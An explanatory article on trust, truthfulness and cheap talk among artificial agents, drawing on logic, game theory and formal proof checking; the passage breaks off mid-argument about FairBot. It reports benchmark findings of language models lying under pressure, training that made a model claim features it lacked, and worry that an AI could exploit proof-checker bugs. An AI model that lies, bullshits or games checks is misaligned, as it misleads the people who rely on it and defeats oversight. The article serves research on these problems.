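# Trust, truthfulness and reliance on others' arguments among cooperating artificial agents

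## What does it mean for one artificial agent to trust another's argument?

An artificial agent is a program or robot that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Many newer ones are language-model agents, which use a large language model (a system trained on vast amounts of text) to read messages, reason and choose actions. Agents that work together tell each other facts, make promises and offer reasons, and each must decide how much another's reasons should change its own conclusions.

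Two delivery robots from different firms share a single charger, and both are running low. One tells the other, "I should go first, because my battery will fail before yours." The listener cannot see the speaker's battery gauge. Giving way to a false message could leave the listener stranded in a corridor with its parcels still aboard, while ignoring a true one could strand the other robot.

A speaker that claims to need the charger is dishonest if it knows its battery will last without it. It may instead be sincere but incompetent, because its gauge is faulty or because it guessed at the listener's battery level, which it cannot read. Even if everything it says is correct, the listener gives way on the understanding that the speaker will take only the charge it needs and then leave. A speaker that stays plugged in until it is full breaks that understanding, even though it didn't lie about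 its battery.

*Trust* is an agent's estimate of how likely another agent is to be honest, to be competent or to keep its promises. The estimate can be high for one of these and low for the others. *Reliance* is acting or reasoning on another agent's message without fully checking it. An agent can rely on a stranger it hardly trusts, for example if checking the message would take longer than acting on it.

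### Trust as a research subject

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which programs interact with other programs, began studying trust and deception in the 1990s. Durfee, Gmytrasiewicz and Rosenschein observed in *The Utility of Embedded Communications* (1994) that before then, designers had usually decided in advance what agents would tell each other and when. Electronic commerce made that arrangement look fragile, because programs would soon be dealing with strangers' programs. In May 1998, a workshop in Minneapolis was held on deception, fraud and trust among agents. Falcone and Sadighi Firozabadi reported in *The challenge of trust* (1999) that trust attracted a large and mixed group, while most participants still treated deception as something of a game.

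At that workshop, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone listed the beliefs that make up trust. The trusting agent has a goal, believes that the other agent can bring it about, and believes that depending on the other is necessary or at least better than not. If the other has intentions of its own, the trusting agent must also believe that the other intends to do the job, will not drop that intention halfway, and knows that it is able to do the job. Castelfranchi and Falcone counted the decision to delegate as part of trust. However, keeping the estimate separate from the decision lets one ask whether an agent relied on another more than its own estimate justified.

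Some in the audience objected that people do not trust the agents they deal with at all and want a contract to protect them. The reply was that a contract moves the trust to an authority able to check and punish. *Credible commitments* also move trust elsewhere. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes them as cases where an agent has bound itself to a course of action, so that it cannot back out or would lose something by doing so, and others believe it will follow through. For example, the robots could use a charger that cuts the current after twenty minutes. The listener would then need to trust the charger instead of the speaker's promise.

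Another speaker, Demolombe, put honesty and competence into logic. An agent trusts a source's sincerity about some statement *p* if it is sure that the source believes *p* whenever it says *p*. It trusts the source's credibility if it is sure that *p* is true whenever the source believes it. Together these give the listener a chain:

source says *p* → source believes *p* → *p* is true

If either link fails, the listener can no longer infer the fact from the message. Demolombe also defined two converse properties. A vigilant source believes *p* whenever *p* is true, and a co-operative source says whatever it believes. A listener that trusts a source to be both can learn from its silence. For example, if another robot has not mentioned a failing battery, the listener can infer that the robot's battery is not failing.

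Sincerity and credibility also differ when messages conflict. *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity* (Leturc and Bonnet, 2018) presents a formal system in which an agent can trust the sincerity of two sources that contradict each other, since one of them may be wrong, but cannot trust the sincerity of a source that contradicts itself. So if two robots disagree about which battery is weaker, the disagreement alone doesn't show that either is lying.

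### Assertions and arguments

"I should go first", on its own, would be an *assertion*, a message that states something without giving reasons, so accepting it means relying on the speaker. Mentioning the batteries makes it an *argument*, a message that offers reasons for a conclusion. The listener can then check whether the reason supports the conclusion. If the listener is carrying blood to a hospital, for example, the weaker battery may not deserve priority. The listener can also consult its own gauge, which it reads better than the speaker does.

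The listener cannot check the state of the speaker's battery, so it has to rely on the speaker's honesty and competence for that part of the argument. Trusting an argument therefore usually means trusting the speaker about the steps one has not checked, and trusting its promises about any actions it proposes. A *checkable argument* is one whose every step the receiver can verify with the resources it has. The robot's message would be close to checkable if it came with a battery log that nobody could forge. Without one, the claim about the battery is *cheap talk*, meaning a message that takes no resources to send, binds nobody and cannot be verified.

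### Lies, half-truths and indifference to truth

*Honesty* is saying only what one believes, with no intent to mislead. *Truthfulness* is saying only what is in fact true, whatever one believes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, wrote the distinction out as conditions on every statement S that a system might make:

- Honest: if it states S, it believes S.
- Undeluded: if it believes S, S is true.
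- Truthful: if it states S, S is true.

An agent that is honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, by the same reasoning as Demolombe's. An agent that never speaks is also trivially honest and truthful, but it does not help its colleagues.

Evans and colleagues preferred to hold AI systems to truthfulness rather than honesty, partly because a judge can compare a statement with the world without working out what the system believes. They also noted that if a system is rewarded for stating a falsehood and the rules forbid only insincerity, it can earn the reward without breaking the rules by coming to believe the falsehood. They were writing mainly about what AI systems tell people, but expected similarly high standards to be useful between AI systems too. Their condition for honesty is looser than the definition above because it allows true statements chosen to mislead.

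Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, worked out how such statements differ from lies. In their logic, agent *a* lies to agent *b* about a statement σ when

C<sub>ab</sub>σ ∧ B<sub>a</sub>¬σ ∧ I<sub>a</sub>B<sub>b</sub>σ

that is, when *a* communicates σ to *b*, believes σ to be false, and intends *b* to believe it. Whether σ really is false plays no part. A robot that invents a failing battery has lied even if, unknown to it, the battery is about to fail.

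A misleading true statement, which they call a half-truth, takes more planning. The speaker says something it believes, expects and wants the listener to draw a false conclusion from it, and withholds the correction. In their example, a man tells the woman he hopes to marry that he has a permanent job, but doesn't mention that the company is nearly bankrupt. A robot could do the same by correctly reporting that its battery is at nine per cent while withholding the fact that its last delivery is next door.

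The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for talk that is indifferent to how things are. Sakama and colleagues define it as communicating σ while believing neither σ nor its negation. For example, a robot with a broken gauge is bullshitting if it says whatever will get it the charger. They also prove that every message a speaker wants believed is either sincere, a lie or bullshit. Half-truths count as sincere under this classification, so a listener who knows that a speaker believes everything it says still can't conclude that the speaker is honest.

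All of this assumes that one can tell what an agent believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that interpretability methods, which examine a language model's internal workings, sometimes reveal what the model believes. Where they don't, honesty has no working definition. Experimenters have worked around this by asking the model the same question in different circumstances.

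*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it is under no pressure to say otherwise. The test then puts the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement, and counts a lie whenever its statement contradicts its belief. Ten leading models of the time lied in 27 to 63 per cent of cases. Across 27 models, accuracy rose steeply with the computing power used in training (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives newer scores, covering only cases where the model's knowledge is identifiable. Several models scored around 45 per cent for honesty, but gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3, so language models do not inevitably score low. The test mostly concerns what models write for people, and a model might treat another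 agent differently, but the results still give a listener good reason not to assume that a competent model is honest.

Indifference needs a different measure. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared the probability *p* that a model privately gives a statement with its explicit claim *y*, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Their index is

BI = 1 − |r(*p*, *y*)|

where r is the correlation between the two. If claims follow beliefs, r is near +1; if the model systematically says the opposite of what it believes, r is near −1. The index is close to 0 in both cases and approaches 1 only when claims and beliefs have nothing to do with each other. For a listener this matters a good deal. Someone who knew they faced a perfectly consistent liar could read every yes as a no, whereas an indifferent speaker's answers carry no information about what it believes.

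Liang and colleagues also had models play shopping assistants and controlled what each knew about a feature the customer wanted. Before extra training to please users, a small model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8 per cent of cases where its information showed that it did not, and in 20.9 per cent of cases where it had no information. After the training, the figures were 67.9 and 84.5 per cent. The researchers found that the model had become less inclined to report the facts, though not much more confused about them. The models trained this way were small and are now old, and the training aimed narrowly at immediate satisfaction, so these percentages should not be applied to current agents.

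### Coordination problems and social dilemmas

How much a speaker stands to gain by misleading depends on what the agents want from each other. The robots at the charger face a *coordination problem*. They want their plans to match, because jamming the dock helps neither, but each would rather go first. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "miscoordination" mainly for failures among agents with identical preferences over outcomes. Two agents after the same prize don't have identical preferences, so under that classification the robots have mixed motives.

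Identical aims do not guarantee success either. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which two language models had to clear a path for emergency vehicles. When one was trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, even though each was following a good rule. Models without this training failed in 2 of 40. When agents have identical aims, one can announce its move and the other can adapt, since neither gains by lying, whereas the speaker at the charger might.

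A *social dilemma* is harder because each agent gains by not cooperating, though all do better if all cooperate. In the standard form, the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a lighter sentence for confessing. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. The robots would be in the same position if each could use some of its battery to map blocked streets for the other. Each would save power by not mapping, whatever the other did, but without the maps both would lose more than they saved.

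A promise to cooperate does not remove that temptation. Repetition can weaken it because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains, a player can then use its present move to reward or punish the other's earlier moves. Robots that meet at the charger every day can also agree on *turn-taking*, alternating who gets the better outcome, which requires each to believe that its turn will come.

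### Why agents need each other's reasons

Agents need to argue because none of them sees everything, has unlimited time to think or can read the others' intentions. Because they see different parts of the world, they have something to tell each other, but they can also deceive each other. Castelfranchi, Falcone and de Rosis noted that in GOLEM, their simulated world of cooperating agents, an agent can mislead another about any region the other cannot see. An agent may also have to act before it has received all the information or worked through it, and following another agent's argument is often quicker than finding one.

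Intentions are the most difficult of the three, because a speaker with something to gain has a reason to misstate them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* illustrates the general problem with the used-car market, where a seller with a good car wants to reveal its condition, but the buyer cannot rely on the seller's word and may decide not to buy it. Artificial agents may have a solution that people lack, since they consist of code that another program could in principle inspect.

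An agent that distrusts everyone can still end up with false beliefs. Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, modelled a deceiver that estimates its chance of success by multiplying two probabilities: its estimate of how much the listener trusts it, and its confidence in its model of the listener's mind. With values of 0.8 and 0.9, the result is 0.72. A reckless deceiver, which acts at 0.25 or above, would go ahead, while a cautious one, which requires 0.75, would stay honest. Sceptical listeners, which believe an answer only when their trust reaches 0.75, should therefore deter some deceivers. But in this model a listener that distrusts the speaker believes the opposite of what it hears, so when a distrusted robot truthfully reports a failing battery, the listener concludes that the battery is fine. Sarkadi and colleagues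 chose all these thresholds for illustration and did not measure them.

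## When does it pay an agent to tell the truth, and when should it be believed?

The sceptical listeners that Sarkadi and colleagues modelled apply one level of trust to everything a speaker says. This ignores useful information, because a robot may have a strong reason to lie about its battery but none to lie about a blocked corridor. A listener that can work out what the speaker wants can judge each message by what the speaker stood to gain from it.

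### The value of a message

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (1993) turned this idea into a calculation in *Toward a Theory of Honesty and Trust Among Communicating Autonomous Agents*. They treated speaking as an action like any other, which a selfish agent takes only if it raises its expected utility (the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by how likely each one is). The value of a message M to its sender is

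U(M) = expected utility of the sender's best action after sending M − expected utility of its best action before

A message benefits its sender only by changing what the receiver believes, which may in turn change what the receiver does. If two robots are assembling a bicycle, it is useful for one to tell the other where the front wheel is, but not the temperature of a distant star.

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee (2001), in *Rational Communication in Multi-Agent Environments*, worked through a case in which two robots gather observations for a joint mission. The nearer observation point is worth 2. A better one, worth 4, lies behind some trees, and the first robot thinks there is one chance in ten that its partner can see that point. The first robot scores a plan by the total value of what the pair collects, minus 1 if it travels to the nearer point itself or 2 if it travels to the better one.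 Since its partner will probably stay put, its best plan is to visit the better point itself, for 4 − 2 = 2. If it tells its partner about the better point, the partner will go there and the first robot can take the nearer one, for 2 + 4 − 1 = 5, so the message is worth 3. Announcing "I will observe from the better point" would be worth only 1, because the partner would still not know enough to choose well.

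These figures assume that the partner always receives and understands the message. If that happens only with probability *c*, the message's value falls to 3.6*c* − 0.6, which is zero when *c* is 1/6. The calculation is the same whatever the reason a message fails, so *c* could also be the probability that the partner believes it, and a speaker that nobody believes loses the benefit of its true messages too.

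The 1993 paper also looked at the exchange from the listener's side. A wall hides a goal from one agent, and another agent tells it that the goal is there. If the listener believes the message, it gets 3 if the message is true and 1 if it is false. If it disbelieves the message, it gets 2. Let *p* be the probability that the message is true. Believing is then worth

3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*

which is more than 2 whenever *p* is above one half.

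The listener estimates *p* by asking whether a rational speaker would have sent this message if there were no goal. Here a lie would gain the speaker nothing, so the listener can believe the message without knowing the speaker's character. It must still assume that the speaker doesn't talk idly. Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee's agents speak only when doing so raises their expected utility, but an agent that is indifferent to the truth might announce a goal for no reason.

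Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns the listener's question into a matter of degree. Suppose the listener gave the goal a probability π before hearing anything, and that the speaker would always mention a real goal but would invent one with probability *q*. After the message, the probability that the goal exists is

π / (π + (1 − π)*q*)

If *q* is zero, the listener can be certain the message is true. A listener that initially gave the goal a one in five chance should still believe the message if *q* is below one in four.

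### Phantom goals, endless second-guessing and empty promises

Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee also found cases in which considering the speaker's motives does not help the listener. In one, the speaker invents a phantom goal, and the lie raises the speaker's payoff from 5 to 10 whether or not the listener believes it, so disbelief does not deter the lie. A rational speaker would certainly send this message if it were false, so *q* is 1 and the formula gives back π, the probability the listener started with. The listener has to go and look, or rely on what it already knew about the area.

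In another case, each further level of reasoning reverses the answer. If the listener is inclined to believe the speaker, the speaker gains by lying, so it will lie. A listener that foresees this will disbelieve it. But a speaker that foresees disbelief gains nothing by lying and may as well tell the truth, so the listener ought to believe it after all. An agent's conclusion depends on whether it stops after an odd or even number of steps, and nothing in the situation indicates where to stop.

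In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate is never believed, because the speaker would want the listener to believe it whatever the speaker intended to do. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) points out that belief would not help anyway, since a listener convinced that its partner will cooperate still does better by not cooperating. The promise cannot change what either agent does, so agents that reason this way say nothing. Talking becomes useful only when they expect to meet again and to be punished for broken promises.

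### How much a biased speaker can convey

Most speakers fall somewhere between fully helpful and fully deceptive. They want the listener to be roughly right, but not exactly right. Economists' basic model of such speakers comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and sends a message. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and, in effect, reports only which interval the truth lies in.

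A lecture that MIT OpenCourseWare recorded in 2025 presents a version of the model that is simple enough to solve by hand and fits the robots at the charger. Suppose one robot controls the charger for the next hour and must decide how many minutes to grant the other. It would grant exactly *t* minutes if it could read the other's gauge, but it can't, and it regards every value of *t* from 0 to 60 as equally likely. The other robot, the speaker, knows *t* but wants *t* + *b* minutes, where *b* is its bias. Both robots know *b*, and each one's loss is the square of the difference between the time granted and the time it wanted.

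Exact reports cannot work when the speaker has a bias of six minutes. If the listener took them at face value, the speaker would add six minutes to each. If the listener subtracted six to compensate, the speaker would add twelve, as Farrell and Rabin noted.

An agent may still report truthfully if its reports are vague. Suppose the speaker can say only "short", meaning less than 18 minutes, or "long", meaning more. The listener grants the average need for the report it hears, which is 9 minutes for "short" and 39 for "long". A robot that needs 17 minutes would like 23, which is closer to 9 than to 39, so it truthfully says "short". A robot that needs 20 would like 26, which is closer to 39, so it truthfully says "long". A robot that needs exactly 18 would like 24, which is halfway between 9 and 39, so either report suits it equally. The first two robots tell the truth out of self-interest.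 The one that needs 17 minutes would gain from a small exaggeration, but the only one available is too large.

The same reasoning shows how much detail a given bias allows. The speaker must be indifferent between two messages at the boundary between them, so each interval has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of six minutes, a second interval would be 24 minutes longer than the first, and a third would be 48 minutes longer than the first. Those two intervals alone would take up more than an hour, so this speaker can make at most two messages credible. The table gives the most informative arrangement for several biases. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference between the time granted and *t*.

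| Speaker's bias (minutes) | What it can credibly report | Minutes granted | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | exact need | exact need | 0 |
| 3 | under 8, 8 to 28, over 28 | 4, 18 or 44 | 7.6 |
| 6 | under 18, over 18 | 9 or 39 | 10.5 |
| 12 | under 6, over 6 | 3 or 33 | 14.8 |
| 15 or more | nothing | 30 | 17.3 |

Vague reports leave the speaker worse off too. If a robot with a six-minute bias could only tell the truth, it would always get six minutes less than it wanted. With vague reports, the time it gets typically differs from the time it wants by about twelve minutes. Before reading its gauge, the robot would therefore prefer to be unable to lie, but once it had seen the reading, it would again have an incentive to exaggerate. This is one reason designers might write rules under which telling the truth is in an agent's interest.

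Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but supplied a correct one. The result's assumptions are a bigger problem for artificial agents. The listener must know the speaker's bias, but a robot that meets another firm's robot for the first time may know little about its goals. The model also assumes that sending a message, true or false, carries no direct penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* drops this second assumption and penalizes lies. Speakers still exaggerate, and listeners discount their claims accordingly.

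Two agents may fail to communicate even when both would gain from it. If the listener ignores every message, the speaker has no reason to make its messages informative, and if the messages are random, the listener is right to ignore them. Economists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin considered it absurd for people who share a language. Such people start from what words usually mean and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe that. Agents that write to each other in English also have usual meanings to start from, but agents that have to invent their own signals don't.

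Speakers who share a language can also refuse to answer. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a worker knows which of two jobs needs doing. She gets 2 if the firm hires her for the right job, 1 if it hires her for the wrong one, and 3 if it hires her as a manager who will decide for herself. The firm gets 5, −2 and 3 respectively. If she reveals the right job, the firm will hire her for it and she gets 2. If she keeps quiet, the firm would average only 1.5 by guessing, so it makes her a manager and she gets 3. She has no need to lie, but she does better by saying nothing. A listener can learn something from silence when the speaker volunteers whatever it believes, as Demolombe's co-operative source does, but this worker's silence reveals nothing about the job because she has the same reason to keep quiet whichever job it is.

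### Announcing a plan

When a speaker announces what it will do, rather than reporting a fact, the listener also has to consider whether the announcement changes the speaker's own incentives. Farrell and Rabin call a message *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. They call it *self-committing* if the speaker has reason to carry it out once the listener believes it.

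In their example, two friends want to eat together in a town with three good restaurants and a poor one at the station. Each gets 3 if they meet at a good restaurant, 1 if they meet at the station, and zero or less if they miss each other. The message "I'm off to the second restaurant" passes both tests because the speaker wants to be believed only if she is going there, and if her friend believes her, she will want to go. Without talking, the friends might both head for the station because it is the obvious meeting place, and would get 1 each. Talk can help agents coordinate on a better outcome than they might reach by convention alone.

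Coordination is harder for the robots at the charger, because each would rather go first. Suppose the robot that goes first gets 2, the other gets 1, and both get nothing if they jam the dock or both hold back. "I'm docking now" is still self-signalling and self-committing, so if only one robot can speak, the other should believe it and wait. This message is more credible than the earlier claim about a failing battery, which the speaker would want believed whether or not it was true. But if both robots announce that they are docking, the messages don't settle which one should wait, even though each would be credible on its own. The robots could still jam the dock or both hold back.

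Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, analysed firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one, where the payoffs have the same shape as the robots'. He showed that talk helps the firms coordinate some of the time, but never completely if their interests conflict even slightly. Farrell and Rabin cite a result of Rabin's that, given enough rounds of talk and plausible behaviour, though, each player can expect at least what it would get under the other's favourite arrangement, since it can always give up and let the other choose. For the robots that means at least 1 each. A fixed rule, such as taking turns, may still serve them better than arguing about who goes first.

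### Aumann's objection

Some promises are self-committing without being self-signalling. Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that a listener learns nothing from such promises. Farrell and Rabin set out his argument with two hunters. If both hunt stag, each gets 9. If both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If one hunts stag and the other hunts rabbits, the stag hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter gets 8.

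Hunting stag together is an equilibrium, since neither hunter would gain by switching to rabbits, but it is risky. If *s* is the probability that the other hunts stag, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 9*s* and hunting rabbits has one of 8*s* + 7(1 − *s*), so a hunter should hunt stag only if *s* is above seven eighths. Suppose one hunter says, "I plan to hunt stag." If the other believes it, the speaker will want to hunt stag. However, a speaker who intends to hunt rabbits also wants to be believed, because that raises her payoff from 7 to 8. Aumann reasoned that both kinds of speaker would say the same thing, so the listener learns nothing about what the speaker will do.

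As with the wall, the question is whether the speaker would have said this if it were false. The answer is less clear-cut than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a speaker who gets 8 by deceiving could have had 9 by keeping her word. Farrell and Rabin saw the force of Aumann's argument but still suspected that talk would do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate. Farrell had earlier suggested that the order of events matters. If the speaker has already chosen rabbits when she decides what to say, Aumann's argument is compelling. If she speaks before choosing, she may well expect to be believed, and then her best choice is to hunt stag.

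In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested both ideas on students in Barcelona. One player in each pair ticked a box on a slip of paper to tell the other which action he or she intended to take. Charness changed the pairs each round so that nobody could build a reputation. In the three versions of the game, the risky action was worth taking only if the chance of the other player choosing it too was above two thirds, five sixths or seven eighths, depending on the version.

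When the sender announced first and acted second, 86 per cent of pairs reached the better outcome, compared with 13 to 21 per cent without messages, depending on the version. The announcements clearly carried information, regardless of what senders would have wanted receivers to believe. When senders had to commit to an action before writing the message, behaviour moved back towards Aumann's prediction, as Farrell had suggested it might.

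To test whether people simply feel bound by what they put in writing, Charness ran a Prisoner's Dilemma under the same procedure. Senders announced cooperation 79 per cent of the time, but only 12 per cent of those who announced it followed through, and receivers hardly ever trusted them. So players were willing to lie when lying earned them more, and they believed promises that the sender would gain by keeping. An experiment by Clark and colleagues gave weaker evidence that talk helps. Both players sent messages, and they announced the risky action 81 per cent of the time but chose it only 42 per cent of the time, still well above the 19 per cent without messages.

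All the players in these experiments were people, who, as Farrell and Rabin remark, lie less than game theory suggests they should. The point about timing may apply more directly to artificial agents. A program can choose its action and then write a message to suit it, or it can announce a plan and then choose its action with that announcement in mind. A listener that knows which order the other program follows can better judge how far to trust its promises. Experiments on language-model agents are needed to show whether they behave like Charness's students.

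### Reasoning about a speaker that is free to lie

Economists usually solve these games by looking for an equilibrium. An artificial agent that meets a stranger has a different problem. It has to decide now, with uncertain ideas about what the stranger wants, knows and expects. Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, returned to the questions of the 1993 paper with a model built for this situation. Each agent keeps a probability for every combination of a state of the world and a description of the other agent, including its beliefs and its payoffs. When a message arrives, the listener updates all of these at once. In simplified form:

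P(state, speaker's beliefs | message) ∝ P(message | speaker's beliefs) × P(speaker's beliefs | its observation) × P(its observation | state) × P(state)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(message | speaker's beliefs) measures sincerity, or how closely what the speaker says depends on what it believes. The two terms that contain the speaker's observation measure competence, and P(state) is how likely the listener thought the state was before receiving the message. The chain from message to belief to fact is the same as Demolombe's, but it uses probabilities instead of certainties.

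The model does not assume sincerity. The listener works it out by treating the speaker as an agent that tends to send whatever message serves it best:

P(m) = exp(λU(m)) / Σ exp(λU(m′))

Here U(m) is the speaker's expected utility from sending message m, and the sum runs over all the messages m′ it could send. When λ is zero, the speaker chooses a message at random, and as λ grows, it comes closer to always choosing the message with the highest expected utility. In the full model, the speaker chooses a message and a physical action together.

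This small change affects the example of the goal behind the wall. Suppose that when there is no goal, the speaker can either invent one or keep quiet, and gains nothing either way. Under the formula, it then lies half the time. A listener that initially put the chance of a goal at one in five would raise it to one in three at most after hearing the message, which is below the one half it needs to believe the message. So the fact that a lie would gain the speaker nothing justifies belief only if the speaker never acts without a reason. The listener has better reason to believe the message if lying would leave the speaker worse off.

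Gmytrasiewicz illustrated the model with the Tiger game. Two agents face two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a pot of gold. If both open the door with the gold, each gets 20. If both open the tiger's door, each loses 50, and if they open different doors, each loses 100. They can also wait and listen for growls, which come from the tiger's side 60 per cent of the time. An agent that hears only growls from the left needs seven of them to be 94 per cent confident that the tiger is there, which takes until the eighth time step. If it also receives sincere reports of the other agent's beliefs, and these agree with what it hears, it reaches that confidence at the fifth.

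The listener combines its partner's report with its own evidence. If it has heard two growls and its partner reports 60 per cent, it moves to 77 per cent, the same figure it would reach after hearing a third growl. It also keeps track of where its partner's confidence came from, so that it doesn't count evidence twice when a later report already reflects something it said itself.

In this worked example, both agents have the same payoffs, each knows it, and both are sincere. Gmytrasiewicz only sketched what happens when these conditions don't hold. If the listener suspects that its partner may have different payoffs, it adds a hostile version of the partner to its list of possibilities. The message "probably on the left" might then come from an agent that heard a growl from the right and wants the listener to open the wrong door. If the partner's messages keep conflicting with the listener's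 own observations, the hostile version becomes more probable. Gmytrasiewicz left a full treatment of deception, including what he called a Bayesian lie detector, for later work.

The model nevertheless offers some answer to each of the hard cases of 1993. Faced with a phantom goal, the listener can at least weigh how likely it is to be dealing with the kind of agent that gains from inventing one. The endless second-guessing ends because every agent reasons to a fixed depth and cannot picture another agent as more sophisticated than itself. At the bottom sits an imaginary listener that takes messages literally, mixing what it hears with what it already thought:

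new belief = (1 − *w*) × old belief + *w* × message

where *w* is the weight it gives to the message. This ends the regress by decree, though, and gives the advantage to whichever agent reasons further. An agent that stops one level too early can still be fooled. As for the promise to cooperate, an agent that plans far enough ahead can take into account that a liar will not be believed next time.

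Finding the best plan takes a great deal of computation. Even over a limited number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve every case.

Replacing the nested reasoning with a few running scores takes less computation. In *Honesty, Trust, and Rational Communication in Multiagent Semi-Competitive Environments*, Lam (2004) gave each receiver a score for how far it trusts a sender, based on its own impression of the sender, the sender's reputation and its own attitude to risk. The receiver combines this score with what it would gain if the message were true, and believes the message if the result outweighs its "stubbornness". A sender deciding whether to lie similarly weighs the temptation against its "sincerity". In Lam's simulations, agents that adjusted these settings with experience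 did much better than agents using other strategies of the time. A receiver that has been cheated becomes more stubborn and takes fewer risks, and one that has believed nobody for a long while gradually becomes more willing to believe others again.

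## Which arguments can an agent check for itself, and which must it take on trust?

Lam's receivers and Gmytrasiewicz's listeners both judge a message by judging its speaker. An agent that can check an argument for itself has less need to judge the speaker, and in the best case has no need to.

### Proofs that need no trust in their author

Formal proofs are the arguments an agent can best check for itself. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as a mathematical proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are too many steps for a person. Mathematicians most often use a program called Lean, in which a small component called the kernel checks every step. Lecture notes from an MIT course class everything outside the kernel, including whatever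 a language model writes, as "untrusted search". A valid proof passes the kernel's check even if its author habitually lies.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read in a day. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct. They had checked four things separately:

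1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same proof file.
3. The code proves that statement and no other. Two independent tools compared the theorem that Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

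The fourth check matters because a kernel can have bugs. AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, as Breitner recounts in *Riemann con leche* (2026). Some people began to wonder whether an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. One defence is to run many checkers, since two programs written separately are unlikely to share a flaw. Breitner also wrote a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. The community used it on Alpöge's proof.

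A proof checker cannot verify that a formal statement means what its readers think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so this mistake would be discovered. A mistake that made the statement true but trivial would be more dangerous, because the proof would pass. A theorem's name is not reliable evidence of what it states either. The Lean community notes in *Did you prove it?* that it is easy to write a complicated statement and call it "TheRiemannHypothesis".

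Reading the statement can be a large job in itself. In 2026 the company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports that its author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code that autumn, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code compiled could easily have assumed so.

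Until recently, few arguments were written as formal proofs because writing them took too long. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, according to Hales. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Artificial agents may therefore be able to offer one another proofs of anything they can state mathematically, including statements about how a program will behave.

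### Cooperation by proof

As the previous section explained, agents in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma never believe a promise to cooperate. But agents that can read each other's source code don't have to rely on promises. Suppose the two robots can each spend some battery mapping blocked streets for the other. Each gets 2 if both map and 1 if neither does. If only one maps, it gets 0 and the other gets 3.

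In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz considered a program that cooperates only if the other program is an exact copy of itself. If both robots run it, both map, and neither robot's designer could gain by installing a different program. But if one firm adds even a comment to its copy of the code, the two programs no longer match and both robots stop mapping.

*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a more robust program called FairBot. It searches every proof of up to *k* characters for one showing that the other program will cooperate with FairBot. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

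Two FairBots cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. This is surprising because each seems to be waiting for the other to go first, which suggests that both searches will run out. When Critch, Dennis and Russell put the question to some 100 computer science students and faculty for *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), about 95 per cent predicted defection.

The reason is a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s. Write □*p* for "*p* has a proof". Löb's theorem states that if a proof system can prove □*p* → *p*, then it can prove *p* itself. Critch showed that something similar holds when proofs have a maximum length, as they must for any real computer. For two robots running the same FairBot program, the argument goes like this:

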